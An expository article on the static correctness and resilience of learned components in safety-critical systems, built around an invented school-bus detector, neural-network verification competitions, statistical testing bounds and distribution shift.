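# Resilience and static correctness in machine-learning components under changing operating conditions

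## Learned components and the conditions they operate in

A learned component is a part of a larger system that engineers train on data instead of programming with explicit rules. Examples include the object detector in an automated car and a robot controller trained by trial and error. Before release, engineers usually check such a component against a specification, a statement of which outputs are acceptable for which inputs. The check covers one frozen version of the model on one fixed set or distribution of inputs, and a component that passes it has static correctness.

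The conditions in which a learned component operates keep changing after it is trained. Cameras age, cities buy new vehicles, and people take up electric scooters that nobody was riding when engineers collected the training data. When such changes reduce performance, a resilient system limits the loss, restores performance, and adapts. Evidence of static correctness does not necessarily show that a system is resilient, and much of the difficulty in assuring learned components comes from assuming that it does.

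### From data to behaviour

Most perception components come from supervised learning. Engineers collect inputs, say camera images, and people attach a label such as "pedestrian" to each. A neural network is a function $f_\theta$ with millions or billions of adjustable numbers $\theta$, and training adjusts those numbers to make the average loss over $n$ labelled examples small:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

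Here $x_i$ is an image, $y_i$ is its label, and the loss $\ell$ measures how wrong the network's output is. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a consensus study by a committee of the US National Academies, states that training rarely reaches zero loss and that a network with zero loss on its training images can still be wrong on new ones.

The loss is also an average, so fifty rare images among 100,000 barely change it. Standard losses also don't weight mistakes by how dangerous they are. Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues (2024) point out in *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* that classifying a person as road is far worse than classifying a bus as a truck, a difference engineers have to add to the loss by hand or reflect in their choice of data.

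A learned controller maps a state to an action. For a car, the state might be its speed, its offset from the lane centre and the gap to the vehicle ahead, and the action might be a steering angle and a brake pressure. In reinforcement learning, the training algorithm tries actions, receives numerical rewards, and adjusts the mapping (the policy) to increase the total reward over time. According to the National Academies committee, people often first operate the machine by hand to record good trajectories, and early versions of the controller then add more varied ones.

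Designers can usually state a controller's requirements mathematically. For example, "the car stays within half a metre of the lane centre" can be written as an inequality that must hold at every moment. *Challenges of engineering safe and secure highly automated vehicles* (2021) contrasts this with perception, for which it is unclear how anyone could write the requirement in a formal language.

### The school-bus detector

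The following example is invented, is not based on any company's product, and will recur in later sections. In the United States, drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lamps. An automated car has a front camera and a learned detector that takes two seconds of video and outputs one of three labels: no stopped school bus, stopped school bus with signals off, or stopped school bus with signals on. The detector needs two seconds of video because the lamps flash, so a single frame may show them unlit.

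The engineers collected 100,000 labelled clips in one city over one school year. They trained the detector on 80,000 of them and kept the other 20,000 for testing. The car is meant to work on that city's streets at up to 45 miles an hour, by day or night, when there is no snow.

### Training data as the specification

A handwritten specification for the detector might be "output *signals on* exactly when the red lamps flash or the stop arm is out". The sentence is clear, but it describes lamps and arms, while the detector's input is a grid of colour values, and nobody has a rule for identifying lamps or arms from those values. In *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, Salay and Czarnecki (2018) argue that human categories such as "pedestrian" can be only partly specified by rules and also need examples. An engineer interviewed for *An investigation of challenges encountered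 when specifying training data and runtime monitors* (2023) described a related problem, in which a requirement stated that images should contain a road but did not specify what properties the road should have.

Training examples serve the purpose for a learned component that written requirements serve for other components. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) concludes that the dataset is part of the system specification and must meet the same standards of correctness and completeness as any other part. The National Academies committee goes further, stating that the specification of a learning component is a set of training examples.

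Salay and Czarnecki had already objected that a training set is no adequate substitute for a specification, because a specification covers a potentially infinite set of cases and a training set covers only the cases in it. Training doesn't count as verification either, since a trained model fits its training set by construction. The disagreement is mostly over the word "specification". The committee also holds that a specification made of data will always be incomplete, and both sides conclude that the data don't determine the correct output for most inputs.

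Training data cannot cover every image a camera might record. A single frame of one million pixels, with three colour values of 256 levels each, can take $256^{3{,}000{,}000}$ different values, a number with more than seven million digits. Nearly all of those frames are visual noise that no camera will ever record, but the rest are still far too many to list. Engineers therefore assume smoothness. If the training data include a bus at noon and a bus at night, the detector should give a sensible answer at dusk, somewhere between the two. The National Academies committee states that safety depends on this assumption and that some learning algorithms have trouble meeting it. Even defining "between" is hard for images, because every image is far from every other when measured by raw pixel values.

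An incomplete specification also allows more than one model. In the invented city, the stop arm always comes out when the red lamps flash, so one trained network might respond to the lamps and another to the arm, with identical scores on all 20,000 test clips. The two would respond differently to a bus with flashing lamps and a broken arm. Abrecht and colleagues describe it as a general property of deep networks that two implementations can perform equally well on the measure used in training yet have quite different hidden weaknesses. The National Academies report gives a real example, a classifier for telling bears from dogs that turned out to rely on snow in the background.

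### Verification, validation and the V-model

Verification is showing, by proof or test, that a component meets its specification, while validation is checking whether the specification suits the purpose. In *Correctness, confidence, and context*, Shaw (2026) places the two on either side of a line between the world, where people have needs, and the machine, which has specifications. She considers turning a need into a specification particularly hard because it requires understanding both the world and the machine, and because people never write down much of what they know about the world.

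The school-bus detector could pass verification and still fail validation. School buses commonly flash amber lamps just before the red ones. The engineers' labelling rule mentions only red lamps and the stop arm, so a stopped bus with amber lamps flashing counts as "signals off". A detector could follow that rule without error, and the car might still pull past the bus as the door opens.

Safety engineers organise this work along the V-model. The left arm of the V runs down from requirements through design to implementation, with each level refining the one above it. The right arm runs up through tests against the matching levels of the design to validation of the whole system. The purpose is to find errors early, since errors found late cost far more to fix.

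Everything on the left arm presupposes that somebody can write the requirements down. Salay and Czarnecki went through the software part of ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for road vehicles, and estimated how much of its recommended practice survives when that fails. They weighted each method by how strongly the standard recommends it:

| Condition | Verification methods still usable | Testing methods still usable |
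|---|---|---|
| No specification, but people can read how the component works | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| A specification, but people cannot read how the component works | 0.26 | 0.97 |

A neural network for perception usually has both defects, a combination the figures do not cover. The figures rest on two researchers' judgement of which methods apply, so the decimals deserve little weight. The loss is still large on any reading, and it falls on the activities the standard relies on most.

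The National Academies committee keeps the V-model but changes the work done at each stage. On the left side, engineers divide the intended operating conditions into a catalogue of scenarios and specify how much data each component needs for each scenario and how varied that data must be. Implementation means collecting the data and training the model. On the right side, a separate team uses its own data to measure the error rate in each scenario, so that good performance in common situations cannot hide bad performance in rare ones.

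### Why safety belongs to the whole system

Engineers speak of safety only for systems, because a detector cannot hurt anyone without a car, a road and a person. The National Academies committee defines safety as risk (how often harm occurs, combined with how severe it is) below a level that society tolerates. The textbook chapter *Safety* gives an example from the safety researcher Nancy Leveson. Thicker walls make a gas tank less likely to burst, but if it does, the pressure may be higher and the explosion worse. A relief valve makes the tank safer even if its walls stay thin.

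Component errors therefore do not correspond one to one with system hazards. Abrecht and colleagues give the example of an unfamiliar road sign that requires drivers to stop. The car may drive on if the network misses the sign, but if the network mistakes it for a different sign that also requires stopping, the car behaves correctly even though the output is wrong.

The National Academies committee compares the 97.0 percent accuracy it reports for the best classifier on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, with an error rate of $10^{-9}$, a common baseline for safety-critical systems. The comparison is loose, since ImageNet scores measure errors per photograph and safety standards usually measure failures per hour of operation. But no plausible conversion closes a gap that large, and the committee concludes that existing learning methods alone cannot close it. System design has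 to make up the difference with other sensors, independent checks and cautious driving. In the invented case, the car could slow to walking pace beside any stopped bus, whatever the detector's output.

Studying a single component closely is still worthwhile, because whoever designs those safeguards has to know how often and on what kinds of input the detector fails, and whether anything signals the failure when it happens.

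### The operational design domain and the open world

The makers of an automated car state its operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which they designed it to function. The automotive standard SAE J3016 says these conditions include environmental, geographical and time-of-day restrictions, and the presence or absence of certain kinds of traffic and road. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) reports that the European aviation regulator EASA has adapted the definition to cover a single machine-learning constituent as well as a whole vehicle.

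An ODD sets limits on operating conditions but does not list every situation within them. Even for testing, *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) assumes that nobody can enumerate every conceivable driving situation and says that test cases should instead cover the essential scenarios of the design. Engineers can specify an intersection by its lanes, lights and weather, but Abrecht and colleagues note that the combinations at the pixel level are practically infinite.

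As a result, an input can satisfy every condition of the ODD and still be unlike anything in the training data. Dario and colleagues, who work with a detector that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft, treat such inputs as a separate threat from departures from the ODD. For the school-bus detector, suppose every bus in the 100,000 training clips had round lamps, and the district buys buses with a flat bar of LED lamps above the rear window. If one of the new buses stops on an ordinary city street at noon in dry weather, the car is within its ODD, even though the training data contains no bus like this one.

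An environment that keeps producing such cases is an open world. A closed world is one that engineers have fully mapped and modelled, and a fenced-off industrial robot's environment comes much closer to that than a car's. The National Academies committee concludes that systems in open worlds must detect novelty, respond to it appropriately, and keep adapting as novelties turn up. Its Finding 3-3 combines these into an "outer loop" around the component's ordinary operation, in which the system detects and characterises a novelty, and engineers collect data on it and retrain the component to handle it. They may also have to change other parts, since a new kind of vehicle can require different path planning. The retrained model needs fresh verification data.

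The finding is the judgement of a committee that surveyed the field at the end of 2024, not the result of an experiment. Industrial practice is consistent with this finding. Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2024), in *Expanding the classical V-model for the development of complex systems incorporating AI*, describe Tesla's version, the "data engine". New networks run silently in customers' cars, and more than 200 triggers flag moments when a network is probably wrong. Tesla then labels the recordings and retrains, tests and redeploys the network. Ullrich and colleagues add that a network needs a safety argument before it can move from running silently to controlling the car, and that Tesla has given no further information about its own argument.

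The LED buses raise three questions. The first is what a check before release establishes. The 20,000 test clips are evidence about buses like the ones in the clips, and working out how much further that evidence applies takes some mathematics. The second is what a system can do when that check no longer applies. The car meets the new bus today, perhaps weeks before a retrained detector could be ready, and the system needs some way to detect that the old test results do not cover it. The third is whether repeated repair ever ends. Other changes will follow the LED buses, and engineers who fix one failure at a time need grounds for believing either that the list of failures is finite or that whatever remains on it is rare enough to accept.

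## What verifying a fixed model establishes

When the engineers finish training the school-bus detector, they save its weights $\theta$ to a file and stop changing them. The detector is now one fixed function $f_\theta$, and the engineers can try to establish two kinds of statement about it. A proof shows that the output is acceptable for every input in a stated set $\mathcal{X}$:

$$f_\theta(x) \in \mathcal{Y}(x) \quad \text{for every } x \in \mathcal{X}$$

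Here $\mathcal{Y}(x)$ is the set of outputs that the specification accepts for the input $x$. A statistical test uses a sample to show, with a stated confidence, that the failure rate on a distribution $D$ of inputs is no higher than some number $p$:

$$\Pr_{x \sim D}\big[f_\theta(x) \notin \mathcal{Y}(x)\big] \le p$$

The detector has static correctness if the engineers established one of these statements before release.

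### Why engineers freeze models

*Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), the white paper mentioned earlier for its view of datasets as specifications, covers only models that finish learning before the system enters service. Its working group, which included engineers from Airbus, Thales, Renault and the French railway operator SNCF, considered this limit reasonable and pragmatic for certification.

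Rueß and Burton (2022) write in *Safe AI* that safety engineering normally assumes deterministic behaviour, a well-defined operating context and a responsible human to fall back on. Certification also requires a complete and correct specification before operation begins. They argue that AI systems no longer meet these assumptions. Freezing a model restores determinism, because fixed weights running on fixed software give the same output for the same input, but it does not define the operating context or complete the specification.

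Determinism matters most after a failure. Suppose a car drives past a school bus whose red lamps are flashing. Investigators can load the stored weights, replay the recorded clip and get the same wrong label. They can then mask the lamps or the stop arm in the recording to see which change alters the output. If each car's detector kept learning on the road, investigators would first have to reconstruct the weights the car was using at the time.

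Freezing a model also lets evidence accumulate. When a thousand cars run the same weights, every bus that one car handles correctly is evidence about all of them. But the cars also share mistakes, so a detector that misses LED lamp bars will miss them in every car.

### How a verifier reaches a proof

*A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2023) defines a property as a pair of an input set and an output set. A network satisfies the property if it maps every input in the input set to an output in the output set. A specification is a set of properties, and a counterexample is an input for which the network violates one of them.

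Researchers often use ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, as a test case. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe a benchmark of 45 ACAS Xu networks. Each network takes five numbers describing the state of the aircraft and scores five possible advisories, and the system issues the advisory with the lowest score. A property might require that "no turn" does not get the lowest score in any state where another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching.

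A verifier needs to turn that requirement into a number. Let $y_0$ be the score for "no turn" and $y_1$ to $y_4$ the scores for the other advisories. The expression

$$s(y) = y_0 - \min(y_1, y_2, y_3, y_4)$$

is negative exactly when "no turn" has the lowest score. Boetius and colleagues call such an expression a satisfaction function: it is zero or more when the output is acceptable and negative when it is not. The verifier then looks for the worst case over the whole input set:

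$$s^* = \min_{x \in \mathcal{X}} s\big(f_\theta(x)\big)$$

If $s^*$ is zero or more, the property holds for every input in the set. If $s^*$ is negative, the input that produced it is a counterexample.

The input set is infinite, so the verifier cannot try every input. It computes bounds instead, and a toy controller is enough to show how. Let $x$ be a car's offset from the lane centre, between −1 and 1 metre, and let the network calculate the size of the steering correction in degrees:

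$$y = \max(0, x) + \max(0, -x)$$

Each term is a rectified linear unit (ReLU), a simple element common in the networks that verifiers handle. The property is that $y$ never exceeds 1.5, so the satisfaction function is $1.5 - y$.

The crudest method bounds each unit separately. Each lies between 0 and 1, so the method shows only that $y$ lies between 0 and 2 and that the satisfaction function is at least −0.5. This bound is too loose to prove the property, which is true because one of the two units is always zero and so $y$ never exceeds 1.

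One remedy is to split the input set at zero. For $x$ between 0 and 1, the second unit is always zero and $y$ is at most 1. The same argument works on the other half, and together the two halves prove the property. Another remedy is to bound each ReLU from above with a straight line. For any $z$ between −1 and 1, $\max(0, z)$ is at most $(z+1)/2$, which gives

$$y \le \frac{x+1}{2} + \frac{-x+1}{2} = 1$$

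The $x$ terms cancel, and the proof succeeds without a split. Ladner and colleagues report that the best tools in the 2026 competition, like those of the year before, combine linear bounds with splitting and run the calculation on graphics processors.

Splitting can take a lot of computation because each ReLU can be on or off. An ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs, so it has up to $2^{300}$ cases, or about $10^{90}$. Good bounds rule out most of these at once, but no known method does so for every network. The competition's SAT ReLU benchmark shows why. Its networks encode logic puzzles, so a verifier that was fast on every network would also solve every such puzzle quickly, which nobody knows how to do.

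*Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* (Gokavarapu, Gadde and colleagues, 2026) states that any verifier guaranteed to settle every question must take exponential time on some networks. That conclusion depends on the widely believed but unproved assumption that the puzzles have no fast general solution. The worst cases are also not typical, and in 2026 four tools solved all 100 of the benchmark's puzzles.

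A falsifier is a cheaper kind of tool that only looks for counterexamples, for instance by starting at random inputs and following the slope of the satisfaction function downhill. Any counterexample it finds is real, but finding none proves nothing, and Gokavarapu and colleagues criticise the common habit of calling a model robust because an attack on it failed. One competition benchmark contains counterexamples that its designers made hard for standard slope-following searches to find. The overall winner, a tool called α,β-CROWN, found counterexamples in 45 of the 60 instances. A deliberately simple entry that relied on a standard search found none. (The α,β-CROWN team designed this benchmark, which may have helped it, but the counterexamples are there all the same.)

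### Collision avoidance and control

The ACAS Xu benchmark has ten properties. Researchers check four of them on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each, which makes 186 questions. In the first attempts, a single question took from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. In 2026 the time limit was 116 seconds, and three tools answered all 186. They proved that the property held in 139 cases and found counterexamples in the other 47, about a quarter of the total. Whether any of those violations could lead to a collision depends on the rest of the aircraft's systems.

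Each of these answers concerns one output at one instant, but safety has to last over time. Rueß and Burton express this stronger requirement for automated emergency braking as $EB(S) \subseteq S$, which means that braking from any state in a set $S$ of known safe states must leave the car in a state that is also in $S$. To prove this, a verifier needs both the network and a model of how the car moves.

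The competition benchmark Cersyve contains properties of this type for control tasks with two to six state variables. Each network includes the motion model, and each property must hold across the entire bounded state space. α,β-CROWN settled all 12 instances, proving six and finding counterexamples to six. Formal verification can therefore cover everything a small controller might encounter, to the extent that the model of the machine it controls is accurate.

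### Small changes to images

Nobody can write down an input set containing all images of school buses. For perception, researchers usually verify local robustness instead. They take one correctly classified image $x_0$ and let every colour value change by at most a small amount $\varepsilon$:

$$\mathcal{X} = \{x : |x_i - x_{0,i}| \le \varepsilon \text{ for every colour value } i\}$$

The output set contains every output in which the original label still has the highest score. With $\varepsilon = 1/255$, each colour value can change by up to one brightness level out of 255. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly and provably still does under all such changes.

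The 2026 competition report gives certified accuracies for image classifiers trained to be easy to verify. On CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes, one network classified 83.5 percent of test images correctly, and the verifier certified 66.0 percent at $\varepsilon = 2/255$. Training a network for the larger radius of 8/255 gave a stronger guarantee but much lower ordinary accuracy, with 57.2 percent of images classified correctly and 35.5 percent certified.

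Some of the gap between the two measures comes from the verifier. At 2/255, a wider network had higher ordinary accuracy, at 85.4 percent, but its certified accuracy was only 60.3 percent. The verifier ran out of time on 14.3 percent of the images for the wide network and 6.6 percent for the narrower one. If every unresolved image were robust, the wide network would have the higher robust accuracy, 74.6 percent against 72.6 percent, so these results don't establish which network is more robust.

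For the school-bus detector, a proof of local robustness would cover one recorded clip and other clips that a person could hardly tell from it. It would not cover a recording of the same bus that starts a tenth of a second later, because thousands of pixels would differ by more than one brightness level. Even if the engineers certified all 20,000 test clips, none of the proofs would cover the new LED buses.

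### What the 2026 tools could handle

The competition has run every year since 2020. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports eight entries and 16 benchmarks in the main track. In 2026, eleven teams entered and the main track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 instances. Each instance consists of a network, a property and a time limit. α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 instances, or 94 percent.

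That is not the chance of settling a question an engineer might bring from work. Participants vote on which benchmarks enter the main track, and the α,β-CROWN team proposed at least seven of the 24. On the other side, several proposers removed the easy instances. Results on individual benchmarks are more informative. These are α,β-CROWN's:

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs that can vary | Proved | Counterexample found | Unresolved |
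|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cersyve (control) | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| ACAS Xu (collision avoidance) | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| MetaRoom (camera movement) | 0.5–7.4 million | 5,376 | 93 | 6 | 1 |
| CIFAR-100 (small photographs) | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| TinyImageNet (small photographs) | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,000 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
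| VGGNet-16 (full-size photographs) | 138 million | up to 150,528 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The National Academies committee judged in 2025 that verification methods were "orders of magnitude behind" current perception models. It based this on competition results from 2022 and 2023, which used small image collections, and cited VGGNet-16 as an example of a network large enough to cause difficulty. The 2026 result on VGGNet-16 is an advance, and it suggests that parameter count alone no longer determines what tools can verify.

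The judgement still looks right for perception. The competition's vision transformers, a type of network common in modern perception, were cut down to two or three layers so that verification is feasible, and they classify only about 60 percent of CIFAR-10 images correctly. The object-detection benchmark uses images 52 pixels square and a much smaller network than the detector it imitates. If the school-bus detector takes ten one-megapixel frames a second, its two-second clip contains 60 million colour values, about 400 times as many as a VGGNet-16 image.

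The properties are also modest. MetaRoom is meant to represent a moving robot camera, but its proofs cover movements of only around a hundredth of a millimetre. The traffic-sign networks, the best of which classifies 96 percent of German signs correctly, had the worst results. No tool proved any of their 45 properties, and α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 36.

The National Academies committee also doubted that local robustness is the most important property for safety. It is useful against an attacker who alters pixels, but simple limits on pixel changes often cannot describe a change in the weather. The committee saw promise in training a generative model to produce realistic changes and then verifying the classifier over that model's outputs. A competition benchmark does this for one kind of change, the slant of handwritten digits, and six tools settled all 72 of its instances. The guarantee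 depends on how accurately the generative model represents real changes, and rain on a windscreen is much harder to model than slanted handwriting.

Finally, verifiers have bugs of their own. Eight of the 13 tools in 2026 gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect or as lacking a valid counterexample, including α,β-CROWN, which gave one. The runner-up, Vibecheck, gave none, although its developers wrote it in two months, mainly with an AI coding assistant. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require each tool to output a proof that a separate program can check, so that users do not have to trust the tool itself.

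### How much a test without failures shows

Statistical testing avoids the problem of scale, because it treats the model as a black box. Suppose the true failure rate is $p$ and the engineers run $n$ independent trials. The probability of seeing no failure is $(1-p)^n$. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this probability falls to 5 percent:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

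If the true failure rate were higher than $3/n$, a test of size $n$ would have less than a 5 percent chance of finishing without a failure. A single failure raises the 95 percent upper bound on the rate to about $4.7/n$.

Suppose the school-bus detector labels all 20,000 test clips correctly. The bound is then 3/20,000, or about one failure in 6,700 clips. But most of those clips contain no school bus. If only 600 show a bus with its signals on, the bound for those cases is 3/600, or one failure in 200, which is far too weak for a car that passes school buses every day.

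The trials also have to be independent, but the 600 clips may show only 40 different buses, filmed repeatedly on the same routes. If the detector's errors depend mainly on the design of the bus, the effective sample size is closer to 40 and the bound rises to about 7 percent. Recording the same buses another thousand times would lower the calculated bound, but the engineers would learn nothing about other designs.

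In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock applied the same calculation to road deaths, taking 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles as the rate for human drivers in the United States. To show with 95 percent confidence that an automated car's rate is lower, its developer would need

$$\frac{3.00}{1.09 \times 10^{-8}} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}$$

without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about twelve and a half years. If one death occurred, the requirement would rise to about 435 million miles.

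The test is also hard to pass. A car as safe as a human driver would cause three deaths on average over 275 million miles and would have only a 5 percent chance of causing none. A car twice as safe would pass 22 percent of the time, and one ten times as safe about 74 percent. So a failed test is weak evidence that a car is dangerous, and developers who want a reasonable chance of passing need either a car much safer than the target or many more miles.

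The National Academies committee compared image classifiers with a failure rate of $10^{-9}$ per hour. Under the $3/n$ bound, demonstrating that rate takes three billion hours without a failure, which a fleet of 1,000 vehicles running continuously would need more than 340 years to accumulate. Nobody can operate a new component for that long before release, so any claim of a rate that low has to rely on proofs, the design of the system or evidence about its parts.

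### What each guarantee is relative to

A proof and a clean test record both carry conditions, and the conditions differ:

| Evidence | Specification | Inputs covered | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu proof | One stated property | Every state in the property's input set | One of the 45 networks |
| Local robustness proof for a clip | The label does not change | Every clip within $\varepsilon$ of the recorded one | The weights the verifier analysed |
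| 20,000 test clips without an error | The engineers' labelling rule | The sampling distribution: one city and one school year | The weights under test |
| 275 million miles without a death | No deaths | The sampling distribution: roads, traffic and weather like those on the test miles | The whole car, with the software it ran |

Verification cannot find the errors in the specification column. A proof that the detector follows the engineers' labelling rule would leave the rule's mistake about amber lamps in place.

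A proof covers a set of inputs with a definite boundary, so an engineer can at least check whether a new input falls inside it. A sampling distribution has no such boundary, so the engineers have no comparable check for the LED buses. Some mathematical results extend a guarantee to distributions within a stated distance of the tested one, but they require further assumptions.

A fixed model includes the software and hardware that run it, as well as its weights. Many verification algorithms assume exact arithmetic, but real processors round their results. Ladner and colleagues warn that the numerical details of how a network runs can change a borderline input from acceptable to unacceptable. To make the competition's results reproducible, the organisers fixed the version of the software that runs the networks. A manufacturer that moves a verified network to a new chip may change its behaviour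 on borderline inputs without changing its weights. Retraining does change the weights, and the engineers then need new evidence or a separate argument that the old evidence still applies.

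## Why a verified model can fail when conditions change

A detector can become less accurate even if its weights stay the same. The engineers measured the school-bus detector's error rate on clips from one city and one school year, so the rate is an average over those clips. That average can change if the detector is used on different kinds of clips or if the correct label for a clip changes. Distribution shift means that the inputs and correct outputs in use follow a different distribution from those in training and testing.

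That distribution has two parts:

$$P(x, y) = P(x)\,P(y \mid x)$$

*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) sorts the changes that degrade medical models into three types. Covariate shift is a change in $P(x)$, how often each input $x$ turns up. Label shift is a change in how common each outcome is. Concept drift is a change in $P(y \mid x)$, which describes which output $y$ is correct for a given input. In cars and robots, shift can also come from training in simulators and from the component's own influence on the inputs it receives next.

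### Kinds of distribution shift

The LED buses change the inputs, because the clips look unlike any in the training data. The labelling rule stays the same, since flashing red lamps still mean stop. A change in the sensor can also alter the inputs, even when the street stays the same. Abrecht and colleagues list ageing sensors among the causes of change, along with the seasons and the arrival of electric scooters, whose riders an older detector would generally label as pedestrians.

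Hospitals have the same problem with scanners. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a paper on software that finds lung nodules in CT scans, cites earlier studies in which medical models did up to 24 percent worse on outside data than on their training data. Some of that gap may be ordinary overfitting, because the models had already seen the data used as the baseline.

Familiar cases can also become more or less common. Suppose the school district moves the first lesson to seven in the morning, so many more buses stop before sunrise. The training data contain only a few buses in the dark, and the detector handles them less well. The National Academies committee describes a medical example, in which developers train an imaging system at a university hospital and then install it in one that treats mostly military veterans or people from rural areas.

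A change in the relation between input and correct output is harder to notice, because the inputs may look the same as before. If the state passed a law requiring drivers to stop for amber lamps as well as red ones, the correct label for every clip of a bus with amber lamps would change, and the detector would get all of them wrong.

*Predicting Call Abandonment in a Health Care Call Center* reports a measured failure in models that predicted which callers would hang up before anyone answered. Their score was the AUC, the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a random caller who hung up than to a random caller who stayed. Models trained on the earliest period with a basic set of inputs scored between 0.32 and 0.38 on the latest period, worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing. Between the two periods, the centre had adjusted its staffing and its staff had become more skilled.

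Adding operational data to the inputs raised the score of one of these models to 0.715. Some of the apparent change in the relation was therefore a change in something missing from the basic model's inputs.

Developers often train on simulated data because dangerous situations are rare and hard to record, but simulators leave things out. For example, LED lamps pulse many times a second, and a camera with a short exposure can catch them dark. If the simulator renders the lamps as steadily lit, a detector trained on its output will not encounter this flicker until it is used on the road.

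### When the component changes its own inputs

Closed-loop shift happens because a component's outputs affect how the machine moves, which determines what its sensors record next. Human drivers recorded the school-bus clips, braking at the distances people usually choose. An automated car that brakes earlier will record the rest of the stop from further back, so the bus will take up less of the picture.

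*Perceive With Confidence* (Dixit, Mei and colleagues, 2024) shows how a change in conditions can invalidate a statistical guarantee. Suppose engineers let a robot drive around some rooms, record where its detector misses furniture, and enlarge the detector's predicted boxes until they cover the furniture often enough. The robot now sees larger obstacles, so it takes different paths and views the furniture from new angles. The engineers calculated the enlargement from the old views, so their guarantee doesn't cover the new ones.

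As a remedy, Dixit and colleagues propose calibrating for the worst view. In each calibration room, they find the smallest enlargement that makes the boxes cover every obstacle from every sampled position. They then choose an enlargement large enough for the required share of rooms. Because this enlargement allows for every sampled position, the robot's path between them no longer matters.

They tested the method on a four-legged robot that had to cross a room of eight by eight metres among chairs. There were 30 arrangements of chairs, and each of two methods ran once in every arrangement. Both used the same detector and aimed for safety in 85 percent of rooms, but the comparison method calibrated for the average view:

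| Calibration | Enlargement of boxes | Result over 30 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Average over positions | 0.02 m | Collisions in half the trials |
| Worst position in each room | 0.73 m | Safe in 90 percent of trials |

The average-view method also misclassified occupied space as free at some point in every trial. Thirty trials are too few to estimate the success rates precisely, but the gap between the methods is large. The worst-view method also has limits, because the chairs stood still and the guarantee assumes that new rooms come from the same distribution as the calibration rooms. Dixit and colleagues removed the shift that the robot causes, but any shift in the rooms would still invalidate the guarantee.

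### When rare cases become common

A change in frequencies is the easiest kind of shift to calculate. Suppose the school-bus detector is wrong on 0.1 percent of common clips and 10 percent of rare ones. If a share $r$ of all clips is rare, the total error is

$$(1 - r) \times 0.1\% + r \times 10\%$$

The total rises from 0.2 percent when 1 percent of the clips are rare to 2.1 percent when 20 percent are rare, although the detector treats each clip exactly as before.

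The original test would have given little warning. Its 20,000 clips would include 200 rare ones, with about 20 errors, and 19,800 common ones, also with about 20 errors. Anyone who looked only at the total of about 40 errors would miss the much higher error rate on rare clips. Training tends to create this difference because it minimises average loss.

A proof holds for every input in a stated set, however often each one occurs. Dietterich (2025), in *Integrating machine learning into safety-critical systems*, wants something similar for components that engineers can only test. He points out that learning theory gives guarantees only for inputs from the training distribution, and that the error can be arbitrarily large if operation concentrates on a region that the training data covers poorly. Like the National Academies committee, he would divide the operating domain into scenarios, and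 he wants good accuracy in every one, however rare.

The arithmetic supports him. If the error in scenario $i$ is $e_i$ and its share of all situations is $w_i$, then

$$\sum_i w_i e_i \le \max_i e_i$$

for any set of shares. A detector with at most 0.1 percent error in every scenario has at most 0.1 percent error overall, even if the rarest scenario becomes the commonest. The National Academies committee's Finding 3-8 reaches a similar position. According to the finding, today's learned components aren't good enough for safety-critical use, since the statistics behind them give little weight to things that seldom happen. The committee wants engineers to redesign the components so that their accuracy is verified, and holds up, everywhere in the operating domain.

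By the $3/n$ rule, the engineers need about 3,000 independent clips without a failure to show an error rate below 0.1 percent, and they now need that many for each scenario. Four kinds of weather, three light levels, ten types of road and three positions of the bus make 360 scenarios, which require more than a million clips, compared with 20,000 in the original test.

Dietterich adds a check on behaviour between the training examples. For two neighbouring examples $x_1$ and $x_2$, engineers compute how far the network ever departs from a straight line between its two outputs:

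$$\max_{0 \le \alpha \le 1} \big| f(\alpha x_1 + (1-\alpha) x_2) - \alpha f(x_1) - (1-\alpha) f(x_2) \big|$$

If a lane-keeping controller steers by one degree at an offset of 0.2 metres and by two degrees at 0.4 metres, it should steer by about 1.5 degrees at 0.3 metres. A network that steers by six degrees there would fail the check. Dietterich warns that the available methods may not scale to large networks. Photographs are also difficult because averaging two of them produces a double exposure that no camera on the road would record.

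Scenario-wise accuracy is still the best way to handle changes in how often each scenario occurs, provided that the list of scenarios is complete and the mix of cases within each one stays the same. The LED buses break the second condition. "Stopped bus, dry road, daylight" is a reasonable scenario, but the detector could pass 3,000 tests in it without any of them including an LED bus.

### How much a shift can raise the error

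If engineers know that a new distribution is close to the tested one, they can put a limit on the damage. One measure of closeness is the total-variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one event. For distributions with densities $p$ and $q$, it equals

$$\mathrm{TV}(P, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\int |p(x, y) - q(x, y)| \, dx \, dy$$

It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with nothing in common.

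"The detector gives a wrong label" is an event. Its probability can therefore rise by no more than the distance:

$$\text{new error} \le \text{old error} + \mathrm{TV}(P, Q)$$

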